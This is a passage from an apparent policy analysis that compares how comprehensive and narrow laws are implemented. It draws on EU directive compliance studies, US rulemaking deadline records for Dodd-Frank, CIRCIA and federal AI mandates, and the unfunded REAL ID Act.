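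The timeliness figures may also exaggerate the effect, because Haag and colleagues count every measure dated after the deadline as late. Governments keep notifying new and revised laws long after a deadline, and Austria notified 92 measures for a single 1996 directive, as König and Luetgert observe. A state that passed a sound law on time and amended it twice after the deadline would score 33%. If complex directives need more amendments later, their scores will fall even where the original law was on time. Dates are also missing for 28% of British cases and 22% of Swedish ones.

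Infringement cases avoid this problem, but the Commission chooses which ones to bring. Haag and colleagues found that governments hostile to European integration drew fewer infringement cases than other governments, and that the gap widened as directives became more complex. They had expected these governments to do worse with complex directives. The Commission may avoid court fights with hostile governments when a complicated law makes the result uncertain. If so, the figures understate violations of complex laws. Another possible explanation is that some rather Eurosceptic countries, such as Denmark and Finland, have very good civil services.

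### Administrative capacity as a buffer

Strong administrations seem to help most when a directive is complex. Haag and colleagues measured administrative capacity with the World Bank's government effectiveness indicator, which is based on perceptions of public services and the civil service. States with strong and weak administrations were about equally likely to face an infringement case over a simple directive. When the directive was complex, states with strong administrations were about 5 percentage points less likely to face one.

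Stronger administrations were more punctual overall, but complexity slowed them almost as much as it slowed weaker ones, and the difference in its effect was not statistically significant. A capable civil service may therefore do more to prevent mistakes than delays, perhaps because even a skilled ministry has to wait for its parliament.

Earlier research on capacity was mixed. Angelova, Dannwolf and König (2012), in *How Robust Are Compliance Findings*, compared 37 published studies of compliance with directives. Case studies consistently found that an efficient administration helps, but statistical studies did not. Case studies tend to confirm their authors' expectations, and in this collection they did so in 57 of 60 tests, compared with 87 of 126 for the statistical studies. Haag and colleagues suggest that results are inconsistent because studies that lump simple and complex laws together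 blur an effect that appears mainly in the complex ones.

Their indicator covers a whole state in a given year, not the staff or money assigned to a particular law. It therefore makes it more plausible, but doesn't show, that a legislature could offset a statute's complexity by funding it well. Governments could also share the work of understanding a difficult directive, but the OECD's *Securing impact through monitoring and implementation* reports that only a handful of member states use each other's or the Commission's impact assessments when they transpose one.

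### Why earlier studies disagreed

Researchers had examined complexity for two decades before this study, with contradictory results. Haag and colleagues list fifteen earlier studies that included it. Six found that complexity was associated with worse implementation, although one of these found the effect only in election years and another found it weak and unstable. Two found that complex directives were transposed faster, four found no effect, and three gave mixed results.

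Late transposition was common in these studies. Mastenbroek's *Surviving the Deadline* (2003) found that the Netherlands transposed almost 60% of directives late, and Kaeding's *Determinants of Transposition Delay in the European Union* (2006) found that five states had transposed only 39% of EU transport law on time. These two studies, Haverland and Romeijn's study of social policy (2007), and Luetgert and Dannwolf's *Mixing Methods* (2009) reached different conclusions about whether complexity caused the delays.

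| Study | Directives | Member states | What stood for complexity | Transposition of complex directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastenbroek | 229, from 1995–1998 | 1 | Number of national measures | Faster |
| Kaeding | 106 on transport, 1957–2004 | 5 | Number of recitals | Much slower |
| Haverland and Romeijn | 67 on social policy, 1975–1999 | 5 | Number of recitals | No difference |
| König and Luetgert | 1,591, from 1986–2002 | 15 | Number of national measures | Slower |
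| Luetgert and Dannwolf | 1,192, from 1986–2003 | 9 | Time allowed, amending or new, legislative procedure | Mixed |
| Haag and colleagues | 998, from 1994–2022 | All | Six features of the text | Slower |

Twelve of the fifteen studies measured complexity by counting recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Recitals are easy to count, but they have no binding force of their own. States must transpose the articles, and a directive with forty recitals may have only a few simple articles.

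Other researchers have used the same count of recitals to measure a directive's importance or political sensitivity, which could have opposite effects on delay. A government may hurry with a closely watched law and stall on one that its voters dislike, so a count that mixes importance, conflict and difficulty could produce almost any result, depending on which directives are in the sample. Legislators also increasingly put political messages in recitals, so forty recitals in a recent directive don't mean the same as forty in one from the 1970s. This matters for Kaeding's sample, which covers 47 years.

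Recitals can't explain the whole disagreement, however, because Mastenbroek's study and König and Luetgert's both relied instead on the number of national measures that a state notified, and still reached opposite results. That number depends on the state as well as the directive. The Czech Republic notifies an average of 13.5 measures per directive and Greece 1.3, a tenfold gap that the complexity of the directives doesn't explain.

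König and Luetgert's method also makes cases with more measures more likely to be classed as late, because one measure missing the deadline is enough. If each measure independently has a 20% chance of being late, a state that passes one measure has a 20% chance of being classed as late, and a state that passes five has a 67% chance. Some of their link between complexity and delay may therefore come from the counting. Mastenbroek's opposite result could mean that ministries see a big job coming and start early, an explanation Haag and colleagues mention for such findings.

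Some of the studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Haverland and Romeijn analysed at most 335 cases. With the spread that Haag and colleagues report for timeliness, an average over 335 cases has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a study of that size would usually miss a 3-point effect. This estimate is rough because the two studies measured delay differently, but it suggests that finding no effect in a small study is compatible with finding a modest effect in a large one.

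Haag and colleagues' measure is better than a count of recitals, though it still includes them when it counts a law's elements, along with paragraphs and points. That count is only one of six components, so any distortion from recitals should be much smaller.

### Length, difficult sentences and vague words

A high complexity score could mean that a directive is long, badly written or both. The difference matters because a legislature can fix bad drafting without dropping any duties. In *Quality of legislation and compliance*, Osnabrügge and Vannoni (2024) tried to separate drafting from length. They studied 21 politically important directives from 1999 to 2003 in the fifteen states then in the EU, a total of 299 cases.

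Osnabrügge and Vannoni counted a state as compliant only if it had transposed all of a directive's goals on time. They relied on an earlier study in which law students from the member states read the national laws and judged whether each one met the directive's goals. This measure is stronger than one based on notifications or infringement cases because it does not depend on what governments reported or which cases the Commission pursued.

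Osnabrügge and Vannoni measured sentence difficulty by the share of words that modify nouns, since a reader has to work through these to find out who must do what. Directives with a higher share had lower compliance. The link was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for the number of words in the directive, because directives with difficult sentences also tend to be long. Difficult sentences may still reduce compliance, since it is hard to separate the effects of two closely related features with only 21 directives. But the result gives little support to the idea that simpler sentences alone would improve compliance with a long law.

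Vague wording was a better predictor of compliance. Vagueness was measured as the percentage of vague words, such as "may", "or" and "perhaps", minus the percentage of definite ones, such as "must" and "never". Going from a fairly precise directive (the 20th percentile) to a fairly vague one (the 80th) lowered the chance of compliance by 11 percentage points. The effect remained after controlling for length, administrative resources, how far each state disagreed with the directive and how much discretion the directive allowed. It also held among the ten least controversial directives, so vagueness is probably not just a sign that governments had disagreed over the text.

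This measure uses a dictionary that was not made for statutes. In a law, "may" often grants a power and "or" often separates items in a list, and neither use makes the meaning unclear. The control for discretion deals with some of this problem, but there is still good reason to distrust the dictionary.

Vagueness is nonetheless the drafting fault most likely to accompany broad laws. If Ohm is right that a law covering all personal information can't specify what it requires of a hospital or an advertiser, comprehensive statutes will tend to use more general words. Osnabrügge and Vannoni did not test this. The 21 directives they studied could be vague because they covered many sectors, or because fifteen governments could agree only on loose wording.

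### New laws against amendments

The closest comparison to comprehensive versus incremental lawmaking is between new directives and those that amend earlier ones. About a third of the cases in Haag and colleagues' data concern amending directives.

The distinction between new and amending directives was only a control variable, but the differences between them were larger than the effect of one standard deviation of complexity. At the same level of complexity, amending directives had about 4 percentage points more of their measures on time, and their chance of infringement was about 6 points lower. With an average infringement rate of 5%, a 6-point gap implies roughly 7% for new directives and 1% for amending ones.

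Some sources give less clear results. Luetgert and Dannwolf treated amendment as one of three signs that a directive was simple, and Haag and colleagues describe that study's evidence as mixed across the three. König and Luetgert did not separate amending directives, but they did separate directives that the Commission adopts under powers in earlier laws, which are often moderate revisions. In their data, 32% of country cases under Commission directives fell into the late group, compared with 48% under directives that the Council of Ministers adopted without the European Parliament. But the share was 31% for directives that the Council and Parliament adopted together, although these were not routine revisions. States had notified nothing in 21% of cases under these joint directives, compared with 14% under Commission directives.

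Amendments have an advantage because the state has usually already passed the main law and put someone in charge of it. Research on "goodness of fit", the idea that states comply better when a directive resembles their existing rules, also supports this. Angelova and colleagues found that goodness of fit was one of only two explanations with consistent support in both case studies and statistical studies. The other was that governments comply better when fewer political actors can block them.

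Both findings favour incremental laws, but they do not show that a series of incremental laws would have worked from the start. An amendment is easier to implement partly because it builds on an earlier law that was harder to implement. If a legislature has no law on a technology, its first narrow statute will also be new. A comprehensive statute can also fit existing practice well if it combines rules that companies and agencies already follow.

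### From directives to technology statutes

None of these studies measures how many sectors a law covers. The closest measure in Haag and colleagues' index is variety of vocabulary, which they say captures a law's conceptual breadth. A directive on many subjects probably uses a wider range of words, but a technical directive on one kind of machine may too. They average this measure with five others, so its separate effect is unknown.

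Their results also give only weak support for splitting a complex law into several simple ones. By their estimates, a directive one standard deviation more complex than average has about a 7.2% chance of an infringement case in a given state, compared with about 3.2% for one that is a standard deviation simpler than average. Replacing the complex directive with two simple ones would lead to slightly fewer cases (6.4 per hundred states), but replacing it with three would lead to more (9.6). This calculation treats every case as equally serious, although an infringement of a large law may affect far more people. It also assumes the pieces would be simple, which is doubtful if they have to refer to one another.

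Few of the directives concern technology. Angelova and colleagues sorted 1,675 directives from 1989 to 2005 by policy field. Agriculture accounted for 31.5%, and industrial policy and the internal market for 30.9%. No category covered technology or data. Some internal-market directives set product standards, and these offer useful lessons for AI rules that rely on technical standards. Farm directives have little in common with a law on automated hiring, whose supervisors may have to learn the technology before they can inspect anyone.

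The EU's best-known technology statutes, the GDPR and the AI Act, are regulations, which apply without national laws to transpose them, so the findings on late transposition do not carry over directly. Governments can still be late with the work a regulation leaves to them, such as naming the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. The infringement results are more relevant, because long and heavily cross-referenced rules are hard to apply correctly whether they are in a national law or an EU regulation.

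## Rulemaking deadlines and backlogs in US federal law

US federal agencies do work that resembles transposition when they write rules under a statute. They face deadlines under statutes of every size, so their overall record is a base rate for comparison with large statutes.

### How often agencies meet statutory deadlines

Scott Atherley compiled the most complete count of statutory deadlines in 2015 for the R Street Institute, a think tank. He found that agencies met 47.4% of 2,684 deadlines between 1995 and 2014. The rate was 46.0% when Congress had ordered a particular action and 50.6% for other deadlines, such as those for periodic reviews or answering petitions.

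Atherley took his data from the Unified Agenda, a federal publication in which agencies list the rules they are working on. He found about 3,800 deadlines for a proposed or final rule, but only about 2,700 had usable dates. Agencies met about 33% of all the deadlines if they missed every one without usable dates, and about 63% if they met every one. That range is too wide to treat 47% as precise, but even at 63%, agencies missed more than a third of their deadlines.

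His other choices mostly favoured the agencies. When an entry gave only a month, he assumed the agency acted on the 1st and the deadline fell on the 15th. He counted temporary rules as final ones, and where he could he left out delays that a lawsuit or Congress had excused. He also had to rely on due dates reported by the agencies themselves.

An on-time rate counts a rule that is one day late the same as one that is ten years late. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) measured the length of the delay. According to *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025), which cites figures from the 2008 article, agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for the more significant rules. Only about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, so neither study shows much about how long agencies take on the rest.

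Nobody seems to have published a newer count for the whole government. In 2023 Mastrodimos still used the figure of more than 1,400 missed deadlines, which matches Atherley's.

Agencies also vary widely around this average. The EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines and the Department of the Interior 63%, while the departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met about 40%. A statute's record on deadlines therefore depends partly on which agency Congress gives it to.

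### Why agencies miss them

Agencies miss deadlines partly because Congress allows too little time. According to the Congressional Research Service, an average rulemaking takes one to two years, and many statutory deadlines fall 12 to 24 months after enactment. If Congress gives every rule about as long as a typical rule takes, roughly half will be late, close to what Atherley found, even when no agency is slower than usual.

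Agencies must also choose among their duties. Bertelli and Doherty, who studied all rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012, treat this choice as a management problem limited by a rule's political feasibility and the agency's capacity to write it. Deadlines speed up rules by only a few months on average, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Agencies usually face mild consequences for missing a deadline. Congress can't in practice sue an agency, so someone harmed by the delay has to. Some federal courts automatically order a late agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as one factor among several (Sylvester, 2024). Even a judge who orders an agency to issue a rule cannot dictate its content.

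Agencies meet deadlines set by courts much more often than statutory ones. Atherley found just under 600 court deadlines, and agencies met nearly 80% of them. More than 500 of the deadlines applied to the EPA and the Interior Department, which were also the best at meeting statutory deadlines, so the raw comparison exaggerates the effect of a court order. But the gap also appears within the EPA, which met nearly 90% of its court deadlines, about 25 percentage points above its rate for statutory ones.

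Court-ordered deadlines may also be easier to meet because someone has considered how long the work will take. In 1993 a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic industrial compound. A first lawsuit over the delay failed. A second succeeded in 2002, and the settlement that followed set dates for a proposed rule in 2004 and a final rule in 2006. The agency met both dates, but the final rule came about thirteen years after the request. Agencies would not necessarily meet 80% of all deadlines if judges enforced them all, because a court order works by moving one rule ahead of others.

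Congress can get a similar result with a "hammer", a penalty that takes effect if the agency is late. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, a narrow statute on food labels, made the proposed rules binding if the agency did not finish the final ones within 24 months. Hammers seem to work, but the Congressional Research Service cites a case study in which an agency facing one neglected other duties and left decisions to junior staff. Kaplaner and colleagues found the same displacement of other work when the EPA took on the Acid Rain Program.

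Some delays come from the White House, which reviews important rules before agencies publish them. The office that does this is supposed to take at most 120 days. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) reports that it held the Food and Drug Administration's proposed food safety rules for a year and removed some testing and monitoring requirements. The agency proposed the rules in January 2013, a year after the statutory deadline. It missed other deadlines under the same act, and in April 2013 a judge ordered it to propose new dates. The act covered a single industry, and rules under a narrower law would have had to go through the same review.

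### The Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act

The Affordable Care Act's reputation for missed deadlines is worse than its record. In 2012, the American Action Forum found that agencies had missed 47% of the act's deadlines and met 53%, slightly more than the base rate. A year later, the commentator Avik Roy found that agencies had finished roughly half of the act's required rules late or not at all. Neither figure is clearly worse than agencies' record under other statutes.

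The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which rewrote US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, did worse. It required many agencies to write about 400 rules, many of them due on the law's first anniversary. The law firm Davis Polk projected that agencies would miss 105 deadlines in the three weeks before that date (InvestmentNews, *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary*, 2011). By the end of 2011, agencies had issued final rules for only 25.5% of the deadlines that had passed, according to the firm's figures (The OTC Space, *Dodd Frank Progress Report from Davis Polk*, 2012).

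Davis Polk kept counting in its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), its three-year (2013), four-year (2014) and six-year (2016) reports, and an October 2015 report.

| Date of count | Deadlines passed | Share of these with a final rule | Share of all required rules final | Share of all required rules not yet proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 221 | 38.5% | 30.9% | 35.4% |
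| July 2013 | 279 | 38.4% | 39.7% | 31.9% |
| July 2014 | 280 | 54.6% | 52.3% | 24.1% |
| September 2015 | 271 | 71.2% | 63.8% | 21.3% |
| July 2016 | 271 | 77.5% | 70.3% | 20.5% |

The 77.5% in the last row is not comparable with the base rate of 47.4%, so the difference doesn't show that Dodd-Frank did well. Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only while the rule was unfinished, so a rule that came out four years late moved from the missed column to the met column. Atherley counted such a deadline as missed permanently.

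The table shows that by July 2013, nearly all the Dodd-Frank deadlines had passed and agencies had finished the rules for 38.4% of them, some late. So at most about 38% were on time, at least nine points below the base rate, and the real gap is probably bigger.

After the first two years the work slowed. Agencies finished 123 rules by July 2012 and another 151 in the following four years. In July 2016, six years after enactment, they had not yet proposed 80 of the 390 rules then on the list. Deadlines seem to have influenced which rules agencies finished first. By that date they had finished 210 of the 271 rules whose deadlines had passed (77%), but only 64 of the other 119 (54%). However, Congress may have put deadlines on the rules it found most urgent, which agencies might have finished first anyway.

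Progress on Dodd-Frank rules varied widely between agencies. *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (Fortune, 2014) reported that by July 2014 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had finished 50 of its 60 rules, the bank regulators 70 of 135, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 42 of 95. All of them were implementing the same broad law, for much the same industry and under the same Congress. The number of rules each had to write may explain some of the difference. Joint rulemaking may too, since several bank regulators often had to agree on one text, which would fit Pressman and Wildavsky's argument that implementation gets harder as more agreements are needed.

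Even the number of completed rules is uncertain. According to a House Financial Services Committee tracker cited by Wu, agencies had written only 224 of more than 400 Dodd-Frank rules by May 2023, and not all of those were final. Davis Polk had already counted 274 final rules in 2016. The two counts must measure different things, so the choice between them can make the law look better or worse.

### Were the large laws worse, or only more visible?

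The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, another large statute, did worse than either. They required the EPA to take 338 actions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that the agency had been late with 256 of them, or 76%. In Atherley's data, the EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines overall, so it is not usually late.

| Statute | Share of deadlines met on time | Against the base rate of 47% |
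|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, by 2012 | About 53% | Slightly better |
| Dodd-Frank Act, by July 2013 | At most 38% | Worse |
| Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, by 2005 | About 24% | Much worse |

Two of the three laws did worse than the base rate. This is some evidence against large statutes, but the sample is only three laws, all known for their size and delays. The counts also differ in what they include. For example, the Clean Air Act figure covers required actions of all kinds, while Atherley's covers rules.

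Atherley found that agencies met fewer than 35% of the 180 deadlines due in 2011, compared with more than 70% of the 188 due in 2000. Since the totals were similar, the number of deadlines alone can't explain the difference. He attributes the period of poor compliance mainly to the Affordable Care Act and Dodd-Frank, which had set hundreds of complicated requirements with ambitious deadlines.

Atherley's own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The Department of Health and Human Services did most of the work on the Affordable Care Act, and the share of deadlines it met fell from 63.5% in 2005–2008 to 35.8% in 2009–2012, a drop of about 28 points. But over the same years the share fell by about 25 points at the EPA and 17 at the Department of Transportation, and neither had much to do with health insurance or banking, so the decline had some more general cause. Atherley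 notes that agencies also did badly in George W. Bush's first term and better in second terms, perhaps because a new administration needs time to appoint people and change priorities. If the health department's share would have fallen as much as the EPA's or the Department of Transportation's without the Affordable Care Act, the law accounts for only about 3 to 11 of the 28 points, though this is a crude estimate from three agencies.

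Large laws do not explain the low on-time rate either. Excluding all 2011 deadlines raises it only from 47% to about 48%. Agencies miss about half of their deadlines in an ordinary year, and most of those late rules come from statutes that nobody tracks.

Atherley's data probably undercount Dodd-Frank's deadlines. The tenth-busiest agency on his list, the Department of Homeland Security, had 67 deadlines in twenty years. Dodd-Frank alone required the SEC to write 95 rules, yet the SEC is not in the top ten. Some of those rules had no deadline, and one entry in the Unified Agenda may cover several requirements, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that many of the act's deadlines were not counted. Counting them might make the 2011 figure even lower.

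The timing of a law's deadlines may matter more than the law's size. The deadlines for half of Dodd-Frank's rules fell within about eighteen months of enactment, so agencies working at their usual pace would have missed many of them.

### Narrow statutes that also ran late

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 made a limited set of changes to securities law that made it easier for small companies to raise money. Its rules came mainly from one agency, the SEC. Congress gave the SEC 90 days to lift a ban on advertising certain private share offerings, and the agency adopted the rule in July 2013, about a year late. Congress allowed 270 days for rules on crowdfunding, through which companies sell shares to the public in small amounts online. The SEC adopted those in October 2015, almost three years late. The R Street Institute cites a law review article by Caitlin Bubar that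 uses these missed deadlines as its case study.

Rulemakings normally take far longer than 90 days, so the first deadline was close to impossible to meet. The SEC was also working on Dodd-Frank at the time, and had finished fewer than half of its rules under that law by July 2014. Work on the comprehensive law may therefore have caused part of the delay to the narrow one. Comparing the two laws' on-time rates would not reveal this, because the SEC's backlog would lower both rates.

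The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a stronger test because Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) plenty of time to write the rule. The law deals with one practice, the reporting of cyber incidents. Organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, must report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress passed the law in March 2022 and gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

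CISA published the proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, and then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In early 2026, a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding made the agency cancel public meetings planned for March and April. CISA warned that such lapses would probably delay the rule (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). It held meetings in June instead and then aimed to finish the rule in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). By then the rule was 13 months late, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

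CIRCIA imposes few duties but covers many sectors, and that coverage caused much of the argument. Many comments on the proposal asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the burden and align the rule with other federal agencies' existing reporting rules. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) lists the same issues as still open for lobbying during the White House review. A law that required one bank regulator to collect reports from banks would have had fewer objectors. The delay is therefore some evidence that covering many sectors slows a rule down, even under a statute with a single main duty. The funding lapse is not evidence of this, because it would have affected a rule of any scope.

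These examples show that rules required by narrow statutes can be late, but not how often, because the examples are known for being late. A fair comparison would group all statutory deadlines by the number of deadlines in the statute that set them. A researcher could attempt this with the Unified Agenda, which lists the legal authority for each rule, although Atherley warns that its entries don't systematically link statutes to specific required actions.

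### Requirements on federal uses of AI

Lawrence, Cui and Ho's study offers a closer comparison because it covers a short statute and two executive orders on AI from the same period. Executive orders are presidential directives that bind agencies without a vote in Congress. The 2019 order promoted AI research and American leadership, and the 2020 order set principles for the government's own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required agencies to produce guidance and build expertise.

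Lawrence and colleagues split the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had carried out each one. They could verify about 27% as implemented. Agencies had failed to carry out 16% by the deadline, and the status of the remaining 58% was unclear. Many requirements had no deadline and did not oblige anyone to publish anything, so an agency might have done the work without any public evidence of it. The headline figure, "fewer than 40 percent", is therefore a lower bound on what agencies did.

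The short statute did worst, with agencies missing all four of its deadlines. The Office of Personnel Management did not submit a plan for a new category of federal AI jobs by May 2021, or create the category and estimate agencies' staffing needs by July 2022. The Office of Management and Budget did not issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, so agencies could not publish plans to follow it by April 2022. A law with only a few mandates can fail almost completely when one depends on another in this way.

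The 2019 order had a similar weakness. It required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, but the guidance they needed came out about 16 months late. By November 2022, only 5 of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues thought were covered had published a plan. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI. The researchers asked the government which agencies the duty applied to and got no answer. They blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and say vague instructions made this worse.

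President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was much longer, with 150 requirements, and started much better. The White House said that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due in the first 90 days. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), a tracker that Lawrence and Ho also worked on, confirmed that 19 were finished or in progress.

The resulting 90% is not comparable with the 27% for the earlier texts, because it includes partly finished work. The tracker verified 11 of the 21 as fully implemented, or 52%, about twice the earlier rate. The gap also narrows because the tasks due in the first 90 days included setting up task forces and asking the public for information, which are quicker than writing rules. Another 48 deadlines fell in the next 90 days, including one for an evaluation of the biosecurity threats from AI systems.

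Even so, an order with more than three times as many requirements as the three earlier texts combined was implemented better than they were. Stanford HAI gives several reasons. The order defined its tasks more clearly, named who was responsible for each, and set deadlines and reporting duties. The White House published a list of completed actions that outsiders could check. After the earlier study, Congress had held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates. Agencies also got help with staffing, including permission to hire AI specialists more quickly.

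A legislature could copy all of these features in a law of any size, but political backing is harder to copy. The president who signed the 2023 order was still in office when the tasks fell due, and his staff were checking progress. The two earlier orders came from President Trump's first term, and the deadlines in the AI in Government Act all fell after he had left. Executive orders also avoid some of the steps that delay statutes, because most of the early tasks needed no public comment period or new money from Congress. The 2023 order is therefore evidence that agencies can carry out a long list of mandates quickly, but weaker evidence that they would do so under a comprehensive statute.

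The order was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Congress had written one of the older duties, the requirement that agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023, so no president can cancel that duty alone.

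## Unfunded mandates in narrow technology laws

A narrow law can still cost billions if, for example, it requires every owner of a device to install it. Congress passed narrow laws on driving licences in 2005 and railway safety systems in 2008, but provided only a small part of the money needed. Both were implemented years late. Lack of money may explain the delays, but of two other narrow laws that were generously funded, one also stalled.

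### What counts as an unfunded mandate

The Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021) explains how the US Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 (UMRA) defines an unfunded mandate. A mandate is a provision that would impose an "enforceable duty" on state, local or tribal governments or on the private sector, or cut the funding authorised for an existing duty. It is unfunded unless the legislation fully covers its estimated direct costs. Congress can do this by putting the money in the bill. If the bill only authorises later spending, a mandate on governments counts as funded only when the law also provides for Congress to revise, abolish or re-enact the duty if the money falls short.

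Most conditions attached to federal grants fall outside the definition of an unfunded mandate, because a state can refuse the grant. State officials reply that a programme as large as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, is voluntary only in theory.

Unfunded mandates are a different problem from understaffed regulators. Under an unfunded mandate, the body that has to do the work lacks the money for it, so the work may not happen. If Congress gives a federal agency a new law to enforce and no new staff, companies still know their duties and may obey them, but few officials will check. Complaints about privacy regulators' budgets are usually about this second problem.

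Compliance costs are hard to separate from unfunded mandates, because the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act also counts a duty on a company as a mandate. By that test nearly all regulation is an unfunded mandate, so the label is little help in assessing any particular law. In practice, a company can often cover the cost by raising its prices, while a state licensing office has to ask its legislature for money and may be refused.

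UMRA allows unfunded mandates but requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate the cost of mandates in bills that committees send to the floor, much as Colorado's fiscal note did for the state's AI act. If a bill would cost governments more than a threshold in any of its first five years and doesn't fund that cost, a member can raise a point of order, an objection that can force a vote on whether to consider the bill. The threshold was $99 million in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023). Members can't raise this objection over costs to companies. Agencies must also estimate the cost of expensive rules, but UMRA exempts several subjects, including civil rights and national security.

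A majority can usually vote to proceed despite a point of order under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (UMRA). Members of Congress had raised 67 of these by the end of 2020, and the three that succeeded all blocked minimum wage increases. In 2009 the Senate set one aside by 55 votes to 44 and then passed the Affordable Care Act. State officials still credit UMRA with deterring mandates before they reach a vote, and sponsors have sometimes rewritten bills to stay below its cost threshold.

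Incremental laws can stay below that threshold because it applies to each bill separately. In 2023, four narrow laws that each cost states $90 million a year would all have been below it, while one comprehensive law with the same duties, at $360 million a year, would have exceeded it. Congress enacted 457 mandates on state and local governments from 2006 to 2019, and the CBO estimated that 424 of them (93%) were below the threshold. Many were probably trivial, so the figure does not show that Congress was evading the threshold, but UMRA does not require anyone to add up the costs across laws.

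### The REAL ID Act

The REAL ID Act of 2005 bars federal agencies from accepting a state's driving licences and identity cards for boarding a flight or entering a federal building or nuclear plant unless the state meets minimum standards. The state must verify applicants' documents, confirm that applicants are lawfully in the country and secure the places that make the cards. The Department of Homeland Security's rule carrying out the act, *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2008), gives the original start date of the ban as 11 May 2008, three years after enactment.

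Officials disagreed over whether the licence standards were an unfunded mandate. Representative Tom Davis said they were not, but conceded that federal money would not cover everything (Route Fifty, *Rep. Davis*, 2005). The department argued that the act binds federal agencies rather than states, and that UMRA exempts national security rules in any case, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO 2008). The department had a point formally, since no state has to comply. But residents of a state that refuses cannot fly on their licences, and the department acknowledged that many states might find that unattractive. The CBO treated the standards as mandates.

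UMRA did not stop the bill, because the official cost estimate was low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 418 REAL ID Act of 2005* (2005) estimated that the bill would cost states and other governments about $120 million over five years. A December 2004 law had already required less strict standards at a cost of more than $100 million, so the CBO compared only the additional cost with UMRA's 2005 threshold of $62 million.

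Later estimates were far higher. Insurance Journal's *Federal Deadline to Make IDs More Secure Not Possible, Study Says* (2006) reported that state groups had surveyed 47 motor vehicle agencies that year and put the cost at more than $11 billion over five years. That is about $45 for each of the 245 million licences and cards that states would have to verify and reissue. The groups had a reason to aim high because they wanted federal money. But the CBO had made its estimate before anyone wrote the rule. It listed costs for document checks, computer systems and staff background checks, but not for recalling every licence holder in the country. In 2008 the department estimated a cost of $9.9 billion over eleven years, more than half of it for the public's time and paperwork. It put the states' share at $3.9 billion, over thirty times the CBO's figure, though for a longer period.

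Estimates of federal funding for REAL ID depend on which grants are counted. In 2008, state groups said Congress had provided $90 million, about 2% of the states' share of the cost, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *State Groups Acknowledge Final Real ID Regulations*. The Department of Homeland Security's *REAL ID Grant Funding* counted $361 million made available from 2006 to 2008, or about 9%. The larger figure seems to include general security grants that states could spend on other things.

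The department published its rule on 29 January 2008, fifteen weeks before the deadline. It offered states extensions to the end of 2009 and then to May 2011, and it gave drivers until 2014 or 2017, depending on age, to get new cards. Those dates slipped too. In December 2012 the department announced that only 13 states met the standards, according to the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for lower immigration. Airports began enforcing the act on 7 May 2025, seventeen years after the original deadline.

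Even then, enforcement was only partial. A 2025 rule with the same title from TSA, the agency that runs airport security, gave federal agencies until May 2027 to phase in the requirement, because only 56% of licences and cards complied in January 2024 (TSA, 2025). In November 2026, travellers without a compliant licence or another accepted document could still fly if they paid $45 (Money Talks News, *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45*, 2026).

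Cost was one of several reasons for the delay. By 2009 at least 25 states had passed laws opposing the act, Fox News reported. Their objections included cost and states' rights, and the American Civil Liberties Union called the act invasive and discriminatory as well as expensive. Full funding would have removed only the objection to cost. States also told the department that they could not comply without a central system for verifying documents, which did not exist. GAO's *Driver's License Security* found in 2012 that a system for checking whether an applicant already held a licence in another state might not contain every state's records until 2023. It also found that the department had issued no formal written guidance on verifying identity for more than four years after its rule, though most of the states interviewed said they needed it.

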